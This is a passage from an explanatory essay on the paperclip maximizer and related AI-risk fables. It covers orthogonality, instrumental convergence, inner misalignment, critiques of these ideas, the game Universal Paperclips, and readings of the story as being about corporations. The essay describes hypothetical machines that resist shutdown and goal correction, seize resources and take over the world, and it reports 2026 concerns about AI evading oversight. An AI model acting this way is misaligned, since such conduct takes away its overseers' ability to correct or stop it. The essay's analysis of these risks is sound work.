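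Russell's proposal to make the machine unsure of the objective is another way to protect the off switch. Quanta Magazine illustrates it with a robot deciding whether to book an expensive hotel room for a woman named Harriet. The robot estimates that the booking could be worth anything from −40 to +60 to her, with an average of +10, and doing nothing is worth 0. It can also ask, which lets Harriet call it off. If every value in the range is equally likely, asking is worth 18 on average, so the robot does better by leaving the decision to her than by booking the room or doing nothing. She approves in 60% of cases, with an average benefit of 30, and in the rest she stops the robot and loses nothing.

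The advantage of asking shrinks as the robot becomes surer of its estimate, and would disappear if the robot knew that the booking was worth exactly +10. The calculation also assumes that Harriet chooses what is good for her, and Russell counts human irrationality among the main obstacles to the approach.

### The two theses behind the paperclips

The paperclip maximizer has all the features of Soares's broom, plus a goal no sensible person would choose and enough power to pursue it across the planet. The argument behind it relies on two claims that Bostrom named and defined in 2012, nine years after he published the example.

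The *orthogonality thesis* is the claim that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal. An agent pursues a *final goal* for its own sake and an *instrumental goal* for what it leads to. Bostrom pictures intelligence and final goals as the two axes of a graph, at right angles ("orthogonal") to each other, and claims that nearly every point on the graph represents a possible agent. The few exceptions include very simple systems, which may not have room for a complicated goal, and minds that urgently want to be stupid, which may not stay intelligent for long.

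The claim is more plausible given that Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends, which can serve any end. Yudkowsky, in *Orthogonality Thesis*, imagines aliens who offer humanity a million dollars in new wealth for every paperclip. People would have no special difficulty working out how to make a lot of paperclips. They would harvest food, do whatever research helped and keep themselves alive. A machine that wanted paperclips for their own sake could reason the same way without the payment.

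*Instrumental convergence* is the claim that very different final goals give reasons for the same intermediate steps. A machine can make more paperclips if it is still running next year, so it has a reason to protect itself. It would also protect its goal, for the reason Bostrom gave in 2003. Becoming more intelligent would improve its plans, and better technology would give it more paperclips from each tonne of metal. Above all, it would have a use for more matter and energy. The same steps would help a machine that wanted to calculate the digits of pi. Bostrom expects a superintelligence without serious rivals to send self-copying probes into space, because one successful probe could eventually bring it the resources of many other stars.

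With these two theses, the argument of the story is as follows:

1. A machine could be extremely capable and have no final goal except making paperclips.
2. Such a machine would have reasons to gather resources and to stop people from switching it off or changing its goal.
3. People consist of usable matter, need resources that the machine could use, and might try to switch it off.
4. The machine is powerful enough to overcome them.
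5. Therefore it would destroy humanity.

The orthogonality thesis supports the first premise, and the instrumental convergence thesis supports the second. The third is hard to dispute. The fourth follows from neither thesis, and the story supplies it by making the machine superintelligent from the start. LessWrong's *Squiggle Maximizer (formerly “Paperclip maximizer”)* suggests that even a machine of fairly ordinary intelligence might take control with some narrow trick if society already ran largely on AI.

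The fourth premise matters because a weaker machine with the same goal could behave differently. Bostrom points out that an agent without easy ways to gather resources may not find the effort worthwhile, and that an agent among equally powerful rivals may find that they have already taken everything. It might also change its final goals so that others would trust it to keep a bargain. A paperclip maximizer that could not defeat humanity would have good reasons to cooperate with us, and might run a paperclip company very well. Bostrom warns that it would stop cooperating as soon as it expected to achieve more by doing so.

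The story also leaves out how the machine got its goal. Perhaps a factory owner asked for as many paperclips as possible and forgot to specify anything else, which would be outer misalignment, as with Midas. The other possibility is *inner misalignment*, in which training leaves the system with a different objective from the one its developers trained it on. In that case, the machine could end up maximizing paperclips even if the developers chose a good objective.

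Soares illustrates inner misalignment with human evolution. Natural selection favoured only success in passing on genes, but it produced people who care about love, justice and good food, all of which were correlated with having descendants in our ancestors' environment. Birth control later let people enjoy some of these things without having children. Soares expects something similar of a machine whose developers reward its behaviour without looking inside it. Its goal may match theirs closely during training and then diverge when it has new options.

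The Midas and broom stories can't illustrate this problem, because nobody trains the gold or the broom. The paperclip story can illustrate both kinds of misalignment, which has caused confusion. Many readers thought it was about a bad instruction, but according to LessWrong, Yudkowsky later said the intended lesson was inner misalignment. The two readings call for different precautions. Developers need a better way to tell the machine what they want if the problem is a bad instruction, and a way to check which goal it actually acquired if the problem is inner misalignment.

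### From possible to likely

People use the paperclip story both to show that a highly intelligent machine with a worthless goal is possible and to suggest that the machines we build will resemble it.

A single coherent exception is enough to refute the claim that intelligence always brings kindness, because that claim covers every possible mind. Using the example to make a forecast requires evidence about how people build AI.

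Both of the story's originators draw this distinction. Yudkowsky describes orthogonality as a claim about possible designs that implies nothing about whether a researcher would want to build a paperclip-making machine. Bostrom adds in a footnote that a combination of intelligence and goal may be logically possible without being easy to produce. *Bostrom on Superintelligence 1* (2014), a blog post about his book *Superintelligence* (2014), makes a similar point by stressing the words "could be" in the idea that a machine could be programmed with stable and overwhelming final goals.

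But in the 2012 paper Bostrom also made a prediction about engineering, that an AI with a simple goal, such as counting grains of sand, would be easier to create than one with humanlike values. Soares gives a reason to doubt this. He wrote in 2017 that he could not build a superhuman machine that maximized the amount of diamond in the universe, however large a computer he had, because nobody understood how to aim such a system at any particular goal. If he was right, a paperclip maximizer would be very hard to build on purpose, and the realistic worry would be a machine that picked up some unwanted goal in training, probably a messier one than paperclips.

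Some critics think that being able to imagine a paperclip maximizer proves little. We can also imagine a scientist who is brilliant in every other field but rejects evolution. That description contains no contradiction, but we would expect someone who reasons so well to accept evolution. Perhaps a machine that mastered every subject would likewise realize that paperclips are not worth pursuing.

This analogy is weaker than it looks. A machine that rejected evolution would make bad predictions about bacteria and fossils, and its other abilities would suffer, whereas a machine that pursues paperclips need not make any false predictions. Yudkowsky defends a strong form of orthogonality, which holds that such a machine need not be any more complicated or inefficient than one with a better goal, provided that the goal is achievable. In support, he mentions formulas for idealized agents that maximize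 any goal they are given, but those agents need more computing power than their whole environment contains. The formulas show that the mathematics of planning does not rule out a paperclip maximizer, but we can infer very little from them about what a training process will produce.

### Does "intelligence" mean two things?

In 2021 the philosophers Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon made a more precise objection. They reduce the case for catastrophic risk to two premises: that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be beyond human control, and that any level of intelligence can be combined with any goals. Häggström (2021) sets out their objection and tries to answer it in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*.

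Müller and Cannon argue that the word "intelligence" has different meanings in the two premises. In the premise about control, it means *general intelligence*, the full range of human mental abilities at human level or above. In the premise about goals, it means *instrumental intelligence*, the ability to achieve whatever goal one has. Ethical reasoning is a human mental ability, so a machine that far surpassed us in all of them would also surpass us in ethics. It could then reflect on its goal and see that making paperclips doesn't justify killing everyone. A machine without this ability might keep its goal, but it would not be superintelligent in the sense that the premise about control requires.

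Müller and Cannon give the example of a superintelligent machine whose goal is to win at Go. Writers on AI risk readily suppose it might think of robbing a bank to bribe its opponent, or of killing all humans to improve its chances. Müller and Cannon ask why a machine that could think of these plans would never think that keeping a promise is better than breaking it.

Häggström replies that the machine can consider that thought, and could understand human ethics better than we do. But it would judge any new goal by the one it already has, so it would nearly always keep maximizing paperclips.

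A paperclip maximizer can sometimes have reason to change its goal. In one of Häggström's examples, a more powerful machine orders it to devote itself to preserving ecosystems. If the paperclip maximizer refuses, the more powerful machine will destroy it and every paperclip it can find. If it agrees, it will get a heap of paperclips the size of Mount Kebnekaise, in Sweden. The paperclip maximizer rewrites its goal at once because doing so will lead to more paperclips.

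This answers the charge of ambiguity. If a machine is good enough at achieving goals, that one ability can explain both how it escapes human control and why it keeps its goal, so both premises can use "intelligence" in the instrumental sense. Bostrom had already supported this reading with a character invented by the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man who cares about his future pain except when it will fall on a Tuesday. Even if we call this man irrational, he could still be a superb planner.

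Häggström admits that his reply is partly circular, because it assumes that a machine can have a stable final goal like paperclips. The reply would fail if three controversial philosophical claims were all true: that objective moral truths exist, that any sufficiently intelligent agent can discover them, and that anyone who knows them must act on them. He doubts that all three are true but doesn't rule it out, so he thinks this possibility reduces the risk without removing it. Even if they were all true, we might not be safe. If the true morality demanded as much pleasure as possible, the machine might replace people with some arrangement of matter that produced more of it.

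### What kind of machine would people build?

Häggström's reply is about whether a paperclip maximizer is possible, and it leaves the forecast open. Ben Garfinkel, a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, addressed the forecast in a long interview, *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments* (Lempel, Wiblin and Harris, 2020). He accepts orthogonality in principle but rejects a picture of AI development that often goes with it, in which engineers make a system more and more intelligent and must work out what goal to give it before some deadline.

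Garfinkel argues that goals and abilities develop together. In reinforcement learning, a system starts out behaving more or less at random, and rewards make it both more competent and more recognizably directed at something. He describes an attempt to train a house-cleaning robot in simulation by rewarding it for removing dust. The robot rips open cushions to get the dust inside and throws away valuables because they are dusty. Its developers would notice this long before it became superintelligent, and nobody would want to use it. To make a usable robot, they would first need better ways of conveying what people want, such as learning from demonstrations or human feedback. On this view, developers have to do some alignment work to build capable systems, which makes the deadline for solving alignment less alarming.

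He also explains where this reassurance could fail. The harm from a bad city-planning system would be much harder to see than a torn cushion. There might be an "unhappy valley" in which alignment methods are good enough to make such a system useful but not to make it safe. And someone who wanted to cause destruction might go ahead with a narrow, ruthless system even after its faults were obvious.

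Garfinkel's other main objection is to inferring what the likely design will be like from what most possible designs are like. Writers on AI risk have often argued that most goals would be disastrous for people if a machine pursued them effectively enough, so we should expect disaster. But most possible ways of building an airplane leave at least one window open. If an airplane has 100 windows, only one of the 2<sup>100</sup> combinations has them all closed, and manufacturers choose that one. To predict a technology, we need to know what process selects its design. This is a serious problem for any forecast based on the number of possible minds. Yudkowsky, who uses that number to support orthogonality, concedes that the same argument would apply to any other property of a mind.

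Garfinkel also doubts that the usual thought experiments correspond to anything in machine learning. They imagine a machine that carries out an English sentence literally and single-mindedly. An employee asked to maximize a paperclip factory's output doesn't dismantle the neighbouring houses, and a system that learns from human examples or ratings how to follow requests is trained on that kind of sensible response.

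These criticisms apply most strongly to the version of the story in which somebody types in a bad instruction. They apply less to the version based on inner misalignment, which Garfinkel discusses in the interview with Lempel and colleagues under the name *mesa-optimization*. He found the idea underdeveloped in 2020, and he expected that if it was a real problem, gradual progress would reveal milder cases first. But his airplane comparison works because anyone can see an open window before take-off. Developers select a system for its behaviour in training, so they could select one whose goal produces the behaviour they want there but different behaviour elsewhere. How reassuring Garfinkel's argument is depends on how early and how clearly such goals can be detected.

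Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, argues that orthogonality does not apply to large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Living things have goals of their own because they must keep repairing and feeding themselves to survive. A language model has no such need, and its goals come from its users' requests. It also acquires human values along with human knowledge, because the writing it learns from contains both.

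Heylighen's broader argument concerns the *frame problem*, the difficulty of working out which facts matter when any action could have countless consequences. People manage because their values direct their attention to what is relevant. An intelligence without such values would face more possibilities than any physical computer could evaluate. On this view, it could not calculate a realistic measure of success, so it would never seize resources to maximize one.

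The argument about language models gives good reason to expect them to start much closer to human values than a paperclip maximizer would. But it concerns only one kind of system, and orthogonality is a claim about all possible systems. A system can also learn about human values without acting on them, as Häggström's ethically well-informed paperclip maximizer illustrates.

The frame problem gives Heylighen's conclusion less support. No physical agent can maximize perfectly, but the danger doesn't require perfect maximization. In Soares's version of the story, the broom looks only for actions that score fairly well, and it can work out without exhaustive calculation that it can't fill a cauldron after someone has switched it off.

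Other opponents of strong orthogonality argue that a machine devoted to paperclips would eventually lose to rivals that valued power or intelligence for its own sake. Every time its understanding of the world deepened, it would have to work out again what counts as a paperclip, and its rivals would not have this extra work. Yudkowsky answers a similar argument by saying that a paperclip maximizer would do science, or anything else useful, for as long as it led to more paperclips. It might also need to win only once, early on, before the extra work had much effect. Even if the critics are right, the winners would have no particular reason to spare us.

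### The stories compared

The remedy a story suggests depends partly on how it ends. In Heylighen's version, Midas dies a lonely death, but the table follows Ovid's version of Midas and Goethe's version of the apprentice.

| Story | Wrong objective | Planning agent | Resistance to correction | Scale of harm | Rescue at the end | Remedy implied |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Midas | Yes: he forgets to exclude food | No | None | One man | Bacchus tells him how to wash the power away | Word the wish better, or have the machine ask first |
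| Sorcerer's apprentice | Partly: he wants water but sets no limit | No | Accidental: the axe produces a second broom | One house | The master returns and stops the broom | Learn how to stop the process before starting it |
| Soares's cauldron | Yes: only a full cauldron counts | Yes | Deliberate: being switched off lowers the expected score | A flooded workshop, or more if the broom is very capable | None that the broom's designer can count on | Limit effort and side effects, and design a switch that the system has no reason to disable or press |
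| Paperclip maximizer | Yes, through a bad instruction or through training | Yes | Deliberate: it protects itself and its goal | The Earth, then much of space | None | Get the goal right, and check it, before the machine is too powerful to correct |

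## How did the paperclip story spread, and how did its meaning change?

For about ten years after 2003, the paperclip maximizer was known mostly to people who argued about AI on mailing lists and forums. It reached a wider public after Bostrom published *Superintelligence* in 2014, usually as a story about an AI told to make paperclips. Yudkowsky later objected that this version taught the wrong lesson. By then, other writers had begun comparing companies and markets to the paperclip maximizer.

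### From the forums to the newspapers

LessWrong's entry on the paperclip maximizer lists dozens of posts, the earliest from August 2008. They include "Extraterrestrial paperclip maximizers", "Ethical dilemmas for paperclip maximizers" and "Is a paperclipper better than nothing?", which drew 116 comments in 2013. The writers assumed their readers knew the character.

Some outsiders also heard the story. In October 2010 a Reddit user shared the LessWrong article with a programmers' forum, where it drew about 450 comments, according to *Paperclip Maximizer* in Know Your Meme, an online encyclopedia of internet culture. In July 2011 a LessWrong user pointed out that the author of *Robopocalypse*, a novel about a robot uprising, had cited Yudkowsky's paperclip scenario.

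*Superintelligence* came out in Britain in July 2014 and in the United States that September. It is a long and difficult book, and the paperclip story gave journalists a quick way to introduce it. *Is Artificial Intelligence a Threat?* (Chen, 2014) began with a superintelligence that "just wants more paper clips". In Chen's account, Bostrom thought the danger came from a powerful, wholly nonhuman agent without common sense. He complained that people picture such a machine as a clever maths nerd and, because of science fiction, expect trouble only if a hostile organization programs it to conquer the world.

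In Chen's account, the machine collects paperclips, realizes it could get more if it were smarter, and improves its own algorithm. As its power grows, it also buys and steals paperclips, and perhaps turns the whole Earth into a factory. Chen summarized the story as "'Harmless' goal, bad programming, end of the human race."

That summary keeps Bostrom's point that nobody involved has to be wicked. But "bad programming" suggests a mistake in the instructions, and a lack of common sense suggests that the machine doesn't understand what its makers wanted. Bostrom's machine might understand exactly what they wanted and still carry on, because it wants paperclips.

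A few months later, the blog Wait But Why published *The AI Revolution* (Urban, 2015), a two-part illustrated essay on superintelligence. The second part alone takes about 78 minutes to read, which left room to explain why the machine would be powerful enough to defeat us, a premise that a newspaper summary has to assume. Urban drew intelligence as a staircase on which people stand slightly above chimpanzees. A chimp can see a skyscraper but can't grasp that anybody built it. A machine two steps above us would be about as far ahead of us as we are of the chimp. Urban thought it might climb the later steps much faster than the early ones, because each gain in intelligence would help it make the next.

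In June 2016 The Economist put the paperclips in a headline, *Frankenstein’s paperclips* (2016). The article called the scenario apparently silly but its point serious, under the reassuring subtitle "Techies do not believe that artificial intelligence will run out of control". In its version the AI "decides to amass as many paperclips as possible" without a programmer's mistake or an owner's order. This left readers with only the machine to blame, whereas Chen's readers could blame the programmers. Bostrom's 2003 paper was vague enough about the cause to allow either version.

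As the story spread, people also misreported its history. Know Your Meme dates the thought experiment to the 2003 paper and illustrates it with a quotation in which the AI realizes that humans might switch it off and that their bodies contain useful atoms. Neither point appears in the paper's sentences about paperclips. The compilers probably attached a later statement of Bostrom's to the 2003 paper. Readers who rely on the entry will think that the original example already included the argument about self-protection.

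### Playing the machine

On 9 October 2017 the game designer Frank Lantz released the browser game *Universal Paperclips*. According to 50 Years of Text Games' *2017*, he made it with Bennett Foddy and Hilary Lantz. It is a clicker, or incremental, game, in which the player clicks a button to raise a number, then spends the proceeds on upgrades that raise it faster.

Lantz told Wired, in *The Way the World Ends* (2017), that he began the game to teach himself JavaScript. He expected to spend a weekend on it but spent nine months. He chose paperclips because the point of a clicker game is to maximize some arbitrary quantity, and he thought it would be funny if the player were an AI doing that. He also told The New Yorker, in *The Unexpected Philosophical Depths of the Clicker Game Universal Paperclips* (2019), that clicker games were "gutter culture", addictive like slot machines, and that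 he wanted to make one because he was a contrarian.

The game opens with a count of zero and a button labelled "Make Paperclip". *Bostrom's Basilisk*, a review from the digital art organization Rhizome, describes how the player then sells the paperclips and buys machines that make more. A program for strategic modelling learns to beat the stock market, and the profits pay for "MegaClippers" far sooner than selling paperclips would. HypnoDrones follow, which advertise by a method the game never explains and bring the whole world under the AI's control. Finally, the AI sends self-copying probes into space, as Bostrom expected a superintelligence without serious rivals to do.

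A writer for Vice followed a friend's progress by text message. For a long time the friend's screen showed that the probes had explored 0.000000000000% of the universe. In the few hours after the last digit changed, the figure passed 1% and then 20%, and the friend, unexpectedly moved, asked the writer to hold his hand.

Players see almost nothing of the world they are destroying. The reviewer in Rock Paper Shotgun's *Paperclips is a scary clicker game about an ambitious AI* watched public demand for paperclips reach 886% but couldn't tell what this meant for people outside. "I am just a computer," the reviewer wrote. Society might have been collapsing, or the AI might have been keeping people alive just enough to buy paperclips, and the reviewer's task didn't require finding out which.

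Schmalzer (2019) argues in *The Ontology of Incremental Games* that the genre teaches players to think like a machine because it merges a game's rules with its fiction. In a war game, the numbers on the screen stand for soldiers, and a player can remember the soldiers. In *Universal Paperclips*, the fictional AI cares only about the number of paperclips, so a player who attends only to that number sees the situation as the AI would.

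The game is especially good at conveying instrumental convergence. A player who only wants more paperclips learns by playing that it helps to have money, then computing power, then control of everybody else. Good deeds can also become steps in the plan. A friend who was playing wrote to Rhizome's reviewer, "I can cure cancer soon", and in another message said he or she was about to release some drones.

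The game is weaker evidence that a mind could value nothing but paperclips, because the players didn't value paperclips at all. They wanted to see what would happen next, and they could stop whenever they liked. But the game does show how easily an intelligent person can spend several hours pursuing a goal they consider pointless.

The game also did not correct the impression that the danger comes from giving a machine the wrong job. PCGamesInsider described the player as an AI "employed with the task of running a paperclip business". Business Insider's *A seemingly benign viral game about paperclips* went back to the 2003 paper and quoted Bostrom on the well-meaning programmers who make a big mistake, but it also said that a superintelligence with poorly defined goals "might not realize" that it was doing terrible harm. In the game, however, the player acts as the AI and knows that releasing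 the HypnoDrones does terrible harm.

### How far did it get?

There are no good figures for the reach of the story or the game. Vice compared the game's spread to a virus, and Know Your Meme lists coverage in Kotaku, The Verge, Wired and several other outlets, but neither gives a number of players. Know Your Meme's entry has had about 56,000 views, and the 2010 Reddit post received a little over 460 points (upvotes minus downvotes). These numbers are small, and they measure interest in particular pages rather than how many people know the story or what they think it means.

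The magazine Skeptic calls the paperclip maximizer "the paradigmatic example" of the threat from AI, which is close to what sociologists mean by a typifying example. The Associated Press article *A look at AI doomsday scenarios* (September 2026) begins with three ways AI might kill everyone: inventing a disease that nobody can stop, starting a nuclear war, or covering the planet with paper clip factories, "as one thought experiment goes". The reporters didn't name Bostrom or explain why a machine would make so many paperclips, so they presumably expected many readers to recognize the idea.

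The article then added checkable details about the nuclear war and the disease, including findings from a report by the RAND Corporation, a research institute. It described misalignment as AI models acting without human authorization, coordinating with other models or evading oversight. That description has more to do with the AI agents companies were using in 2026 than with a paperclip factory.

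The same article quoted Jacob Coxon, who had resigned from the AI company Anthropic because he thought it and its competitors were developing AI irresponsibly. Coxon wanted to get better at explaining how AI would end humanity, but wrote that "it is very difficult to convey specific scenarios". The paperclip story was 23 years old by then, and he evidently didn't think it had solved this problem.

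The Midas comparison is also still in use. On 5 December 2026, Live Science published *AI's 'King Midas' problem* (Walsh, 2026), an excerpt from the computer scientist Toby Walsh's book *God AI*. Midas's name was already attached to the problem by December 2016, when Conn used it in a headline, but the mistake has changed. In the 2016 version, a designer gave a robot the wrong objective. In Live Science's summary, the mistake is a poorly thought-out prompt, the text a user types into a system such as a chatbot. This version suits readers who write prompts every day and will never design an AI, but it moves the responsibility from the company that built the system to the customer.

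The Live Science headline is also about what happens when AI "will do anything to pursue its goal". The golden touch in Ovid doesn't pursue a goal. This version of the Midas story keeps the king's name but adds the single-mindedness of the paperclip maximizer.

### Which lesson did the authors intend?

On 27 October 2022 Yudkowsky complained on Twitter that people had learned the wrong lesson from the paperclip story, which was that somebody might tell an AI to make paperclips and it would do so too well. When people replied with versions of that lesson, he called this "exactly the misunderstanding I'm complaining about" and said the related lesson was "false and not valuable". The forum user who recorded the exchange in *What’s wrong with the paperclips scenario?* wrote that they had started to doubt their own sanity, because the example appeared in practically every explanation of AI risk,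 including Bostrom's book.

Forum users who replied tried to reconstruct what Yudkowsky had meant. In their version, the builders train the AI to provide something useful, but training conveys goals imprecisely, and the AI learns a different goal that happened to produce good behaviour during training. One user suggested an AI that learns to produce things people consider valuable and concludes that mass-produced paperclips offer an excellent ratio of value to cost. This failure to learn the intended goal is called inner misalignment, whereas the popular version of the story illustrates outer misalignment.

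The 2003 texts don't settle the matter in Yudkowsky's favour. Bostrom's paper supports something close to the popular reading, since he blamed a mistake in designing the goal system, though nobody in the paper asks for paperclips. Yudkowsky's post to the Extropians list describes no training process or bad instruction. In it, he argued that devoting a mind to paperclips seems stupid only to someone who judges it with human moral feelings.

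Researchers separated inner from outer misalignment many years later, so it would be odd to find the distinction in a short message from 2003. Yudkowsky remembers a lost message about an escaped AI and paperclip-shaped molecules, which, if it existed, might fit his account better. He has also put the original point more broadly: the world that best satisfies a superintelligence's goal might be one we would consider almost worthless, however open-minded we were about what has value. This broader version agrees well with the surviving post. It also leaves open how the machine got its goal, so it covers both builders who chose a bad goal and builders whose training failed to produce the goal they intended.

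LessWrong users have proposed several reasons for the drift. One is that people kept using the same example. Any single comparison will mislead a listener about something, and nothing corrects the mistake if the speaker never uses another. If the speaker used several different comparisons, the listener's errors would tend to cancel out, leaving what the comparisons had in common.

This explanation is plausible but incomplete, because people did vary the example. They replaced the paperclips with stamps, smiles, strawberries and the Riemann hypothesis. In most of these versions the AI still has a job that sounds harmless and does it too thoroughly, so a listener who had misunderstood the paperclips would have misunderstood the stamps in the same way. The variants would have helped prevent the misunderstanding only if they had changed how the AI acquired its goal.

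Another suggestion is a founder effect: the first people to discuss the subject happened to use paperclips, and everyone after them did the same. That explains why the example survived, but not why its meaning changed. A commenter who defended the popular version pointed out that it teaches a sound lesson, which is that a machine that does exactly what you tell it can satisfy the words of a slightly imprecise instruction and miss the purpose. Writers who used the paperclips to explain this therefore had little reason to look for another meaning. Another commenter wondered why Yudkowsky, who had a popular blog, would watch people misread his metaphor for a decade before posting a rather unclear tweet about it.

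Familiarity probably also helped the wish version of the story. Best's work on social problems suggests that audiences readily treat a new condition as an example of a kind they already know. Stories about wishes that come true too literally are widely known, and Bostrom himself had placed the example in that tradition. The wish version is also easier to tell, because a writer needs only a factory owner and doesn't have to explain how training works.

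In 2023 LessWrong renamed its entry "Squiggle Maximizer (formerly 'Paperclip maximizer')". In the new version, the machine fills the universe with tiny molecular squiggles shaped like paperclips. Since nobody would order such things, readers can't blame the disaster on a foolish order and have to look for another cause. The change also lost most of what made the example easy to remember, since everybody has handled a paperclip.

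The new name doesn't seem to have caught on even among the forum's writers. Of the posts LessWrong lists under the entry that date from after the entry's last edit in April 2023, five have paperclips or a paperclip maximizer in the title and none has a squiggle. The entry still contains much of the older thinking. It concludes that a dependably safe AI would need to be explicitly programmed with human values, or with the ability to infer them. That would address a badly chosen goal but be of limited use against inner misalignment.

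### Companies as paperclip maximizers

While Yudkowsky and his readers were arguing about how the machine got its goal, other writers were asking whether it had to be a machine. In 2017 Elon Musk told Vanity Fair that an AI assigned to pick strawberries might decide to destroy civilization and cover the Earth with strawberry fields. That December the science-fiction writer Ted Chiang replied on BuzzFeed News with *Silicon Valley Is Turning Into Its Own Worst Fear* (Chiang, 2017). He argued that technology companies pursue their goals just as single-mindedly and destroy all competitors on the way to a monopoly. When Silicon Valley tries to imagine superintelligence, he wrote, "what it comes up with is no-holds-barred capitalism".

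Chiang's argument depends on what psychologists call *insight*, the ability to recognize one's own condition or patterns of behaviour. He had found it odd that the machines in these stories could solve any problem but never considered whether their plan was a good idea, until he realized that corporations behave the same way. The people who run them are capable of insight, but capitalism doesn't reward them for using it. He gave the example of Uber, which wanted more drivers with new cars, so it persuaded people with bad credit to take out car loans and deducted the payments from their earnings. He wanted companies to show the insight that the machines lack, and he regretted that governments had left the internet almost entirely unregulated.

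Chiang rejected the theory that technology companies talk about killer AI to distract people from their own conduct. Mark Zuckerberg had as good a reason as anyone to do this, yet he was fairly complacent about AI. Chiang thought the fears were sincere but reflected the people who held them. In his view, billionaires assumed that a superintelligence would stop at nothing because they had taken that attitude themselves.

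The psychiatrist Scott Alexander answered him the next month on the blog Slate Star Codex. *Maybe The Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers* (2018) accepts the likeness between companies and future AIs, because both could be processes that push relentlessly toward one goal, but rejects the inference that the AI isn't dangerous. Fusion power plants would resemble stars, Alexander wrote, but nobody concludes that stars are the real fusion plants and that engineers will never build one. He added that the theory came from the Oxford professor Bostrom and from Yudkowsky, and that Silicon Valley took it up later.

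Alexander is right about the history, since the example was at least fourteen years old when Musk swapped the paperclips for strawberries. This doesn't refute everything Chiang wrote about Silicon Valley. A businessman may find a philosopher's story convincing because it reminds him of his business. But where a belief came from and why people like it are poor guides to its truth. Several of Alexander's readers also objected that Chiang was writing mainly about capitalism. They pointed out that if companies are dangerous for the reasons people give for fearing AI, that doesn't show that AI is safe.

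Chiang's example may even weaken his doubts about the machine. He found it hard to believe that something so intelligent could lack insight, which is close to the objection that Müller and Cannon made more formally in 2021. Yet he also named a class of very capable organizations that, in his view, lack it. Slate Star Codex makes this connection with the example of Facebook, which "knows" that people enjoy meaningful friendships offline, because its staff know it, but has no incentive to act on the knowledge. If a company can understand what people value and ignore it, that is at least a counterexample to the claim that understanding always leads to caring.

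Charles Stross, another science-fiction writer, developed the comparison in more detail at a hackers' congress in Leipzig that same December. In *Dude, you broke the Future!*, Stross (2017) proposed using the history of corporations to see what to expect from AI. Corporations are artificial, the law treats them as persons, and they replace their employees much as a body replaces its cells. He called them "very old, very slow AIs". Within days, Boing Boing (2017) discussed his argument alongside Chiang's, and its writer agreed with both that technology leaders were projecting fear of their own businesses onto computers.

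In Stross's account, Musk already ran several maximizers. Tesla maximized batteries, since an electric car is a battery with wheels and seats, and SpaceX maximized the cargo it put into orbit. Every company also has to make money, Stross argued, or it will go bankrupt or a bigger company will take it over. He described revenue both as the company's hidden paperclip goal and as an instrumental goal, but Bostrom distinguishes final goals, such as making paperclips, from instrumental ones. Since the company Stross described needs money to do anything else, it illustrates instrumental convergence better than a worthless final goal.

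The original story is hypothetical, but Stross could also cite real deaths. He described the car industry, together with the oil, road-building and insurance industries, as a paperclip-maximizing ecosystem that kills about one and a quarter million people a year in road accidents. But that figure includes everyone who dies on the roads, and people drive to get somewhere as well as because companies want to sell cars. To know how many of the deaths come from the pursuit of revenue, we would have to estimate how many people would die in a world with cars but less aggressive car companies.

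Stross was more careful than some of those who borrowed the idea. He pointed out that real companies have several aims, including those of whoever is in charge, and that regulation has restrained them. Cars, for example, did not have seat belts as standard in the 1950s or crumple zones in the 1970s. But he complained that regulators are often slow and that industries can capture them. Uber had been operating for eight years when the European Court of Justice ruled that it was a taxi service. He thought the law would cope even worse with AI that changes faster than courts can act. Although Stross dismissed predictions of superintelligence, his reason for worrying about AI was similar to Wiener's.

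O'Reilly, a publisher of programming books, ran two similar essays. *Maximizing paper clips* drew on Stross to argue that financial software is most dangerous when it works properly, because it then maximizes short-term value for shareholders and ignores everything else. *Strawberry Fields Forever* answered Musk's version with a memory from the author's student days of driving through the parking lots and strip malls of Silicon Valley with a friend, who pointed out where his father's farm had been.

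Rhizome's reviewer found the same theme in *Universal Paperclips* and, crediting others with the observation, called Bostrom's thought experiment "a horror story about accumulation". The reviewer also noted that players have to train themselves early in the game to put paperclips ahead of wealth. That doesn't quite fit the theme, since an ordinary company would stop making paperclips as soon as something else paid better. The reviewer thought this made little difference, because the player is still making numbers go up and turning the universe into a private factory.

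The corporate reading has lasted. *Corporations as Paperclip Maximizers* (Mishra, 2025) applied Stross's argument to education more than seven years after the talk. Chiang had meanwhile broadened his own claim, saying in a podcast interview that most of our anxieties about technology are best understood as anxieties about how capitalism will use it (quoted in University of Notre Dame, *Ted Chiang Publishes Article in New Yorker, Appears on Ezra Klein Show*).

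### The same example for another problem

When a writer uses the paperclip maximizer to typify capitalism, people can investigate actual cases. A reporter can examine Uber's loans or an oil company's lobbying, as Diana Griego examined the figures for missing children. Governments also already know how to apply remedies such as safety rules and competition law. The comparison gives readers who have never thought about machine intelligence some experience of a powerful system that does harm without being wicked.

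The comparison with companies mostly leaves out differences in power. Companies have rivals, and by Stross's figures a typical large American company now lasts less than twenty years, down from sixty in the 1950s. Bostrom expected even a paperclip maximizer to find cooperation worthwhile when it had rivals. Companies also consist of people, who can refuse, resign or talk to a journalist. The machine in the original story has no rivals and no staff, and its makers get no second attempt. Someone who thinks of it as an unusually greedy company will expect the remedies that work on companies to work on it too.

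The goal also changes when the story is applied to corporate greed. Shareholders want a company's profits and can spend them on things they value, whereas nobody wants a universe of paperclips. A dispute about corporate greed is therefore partly a dispute between groups of people over who benefits, but in Bostrom's version nobody benefits, including whoever built the machine.

The writer Nicholas Carr has since changed the roles again. In an essay quoted in *Is AI the Paperclip?* (Nielsen, 2026), Carr calls the story a fable that is really about "people making AIs". He argues that we are the maximizers and AI is the paperclip, because people are harvesting the world's resources in an obsessive effort to improve AI. The most visible part of this effort is the building of data centres, which house the computers that run AI systems.

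In Carr's version, the AI could do everything its makers intend, and he could still object to the electricity, land and money that went into building it. The remedy would be to build less, or more slowly. Anyone who learned the story from him would have a reason to ask about a data centre's power supply, but not particularly about what goal its AI had acquired.

The two worries overlap in the race to build AI. Bostrom criticized a race in which competitors drop any safety measure that slows them down or reduces performance, though Rhizome complained that he never criticized the economic system behind the race. If Carr is right about the obsession, the people building AI are working under conditions that Bostrom thought made a serious mistake about its goals more likely.

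## Why have critics found the stories easy to dismiss, and how good are the replies?

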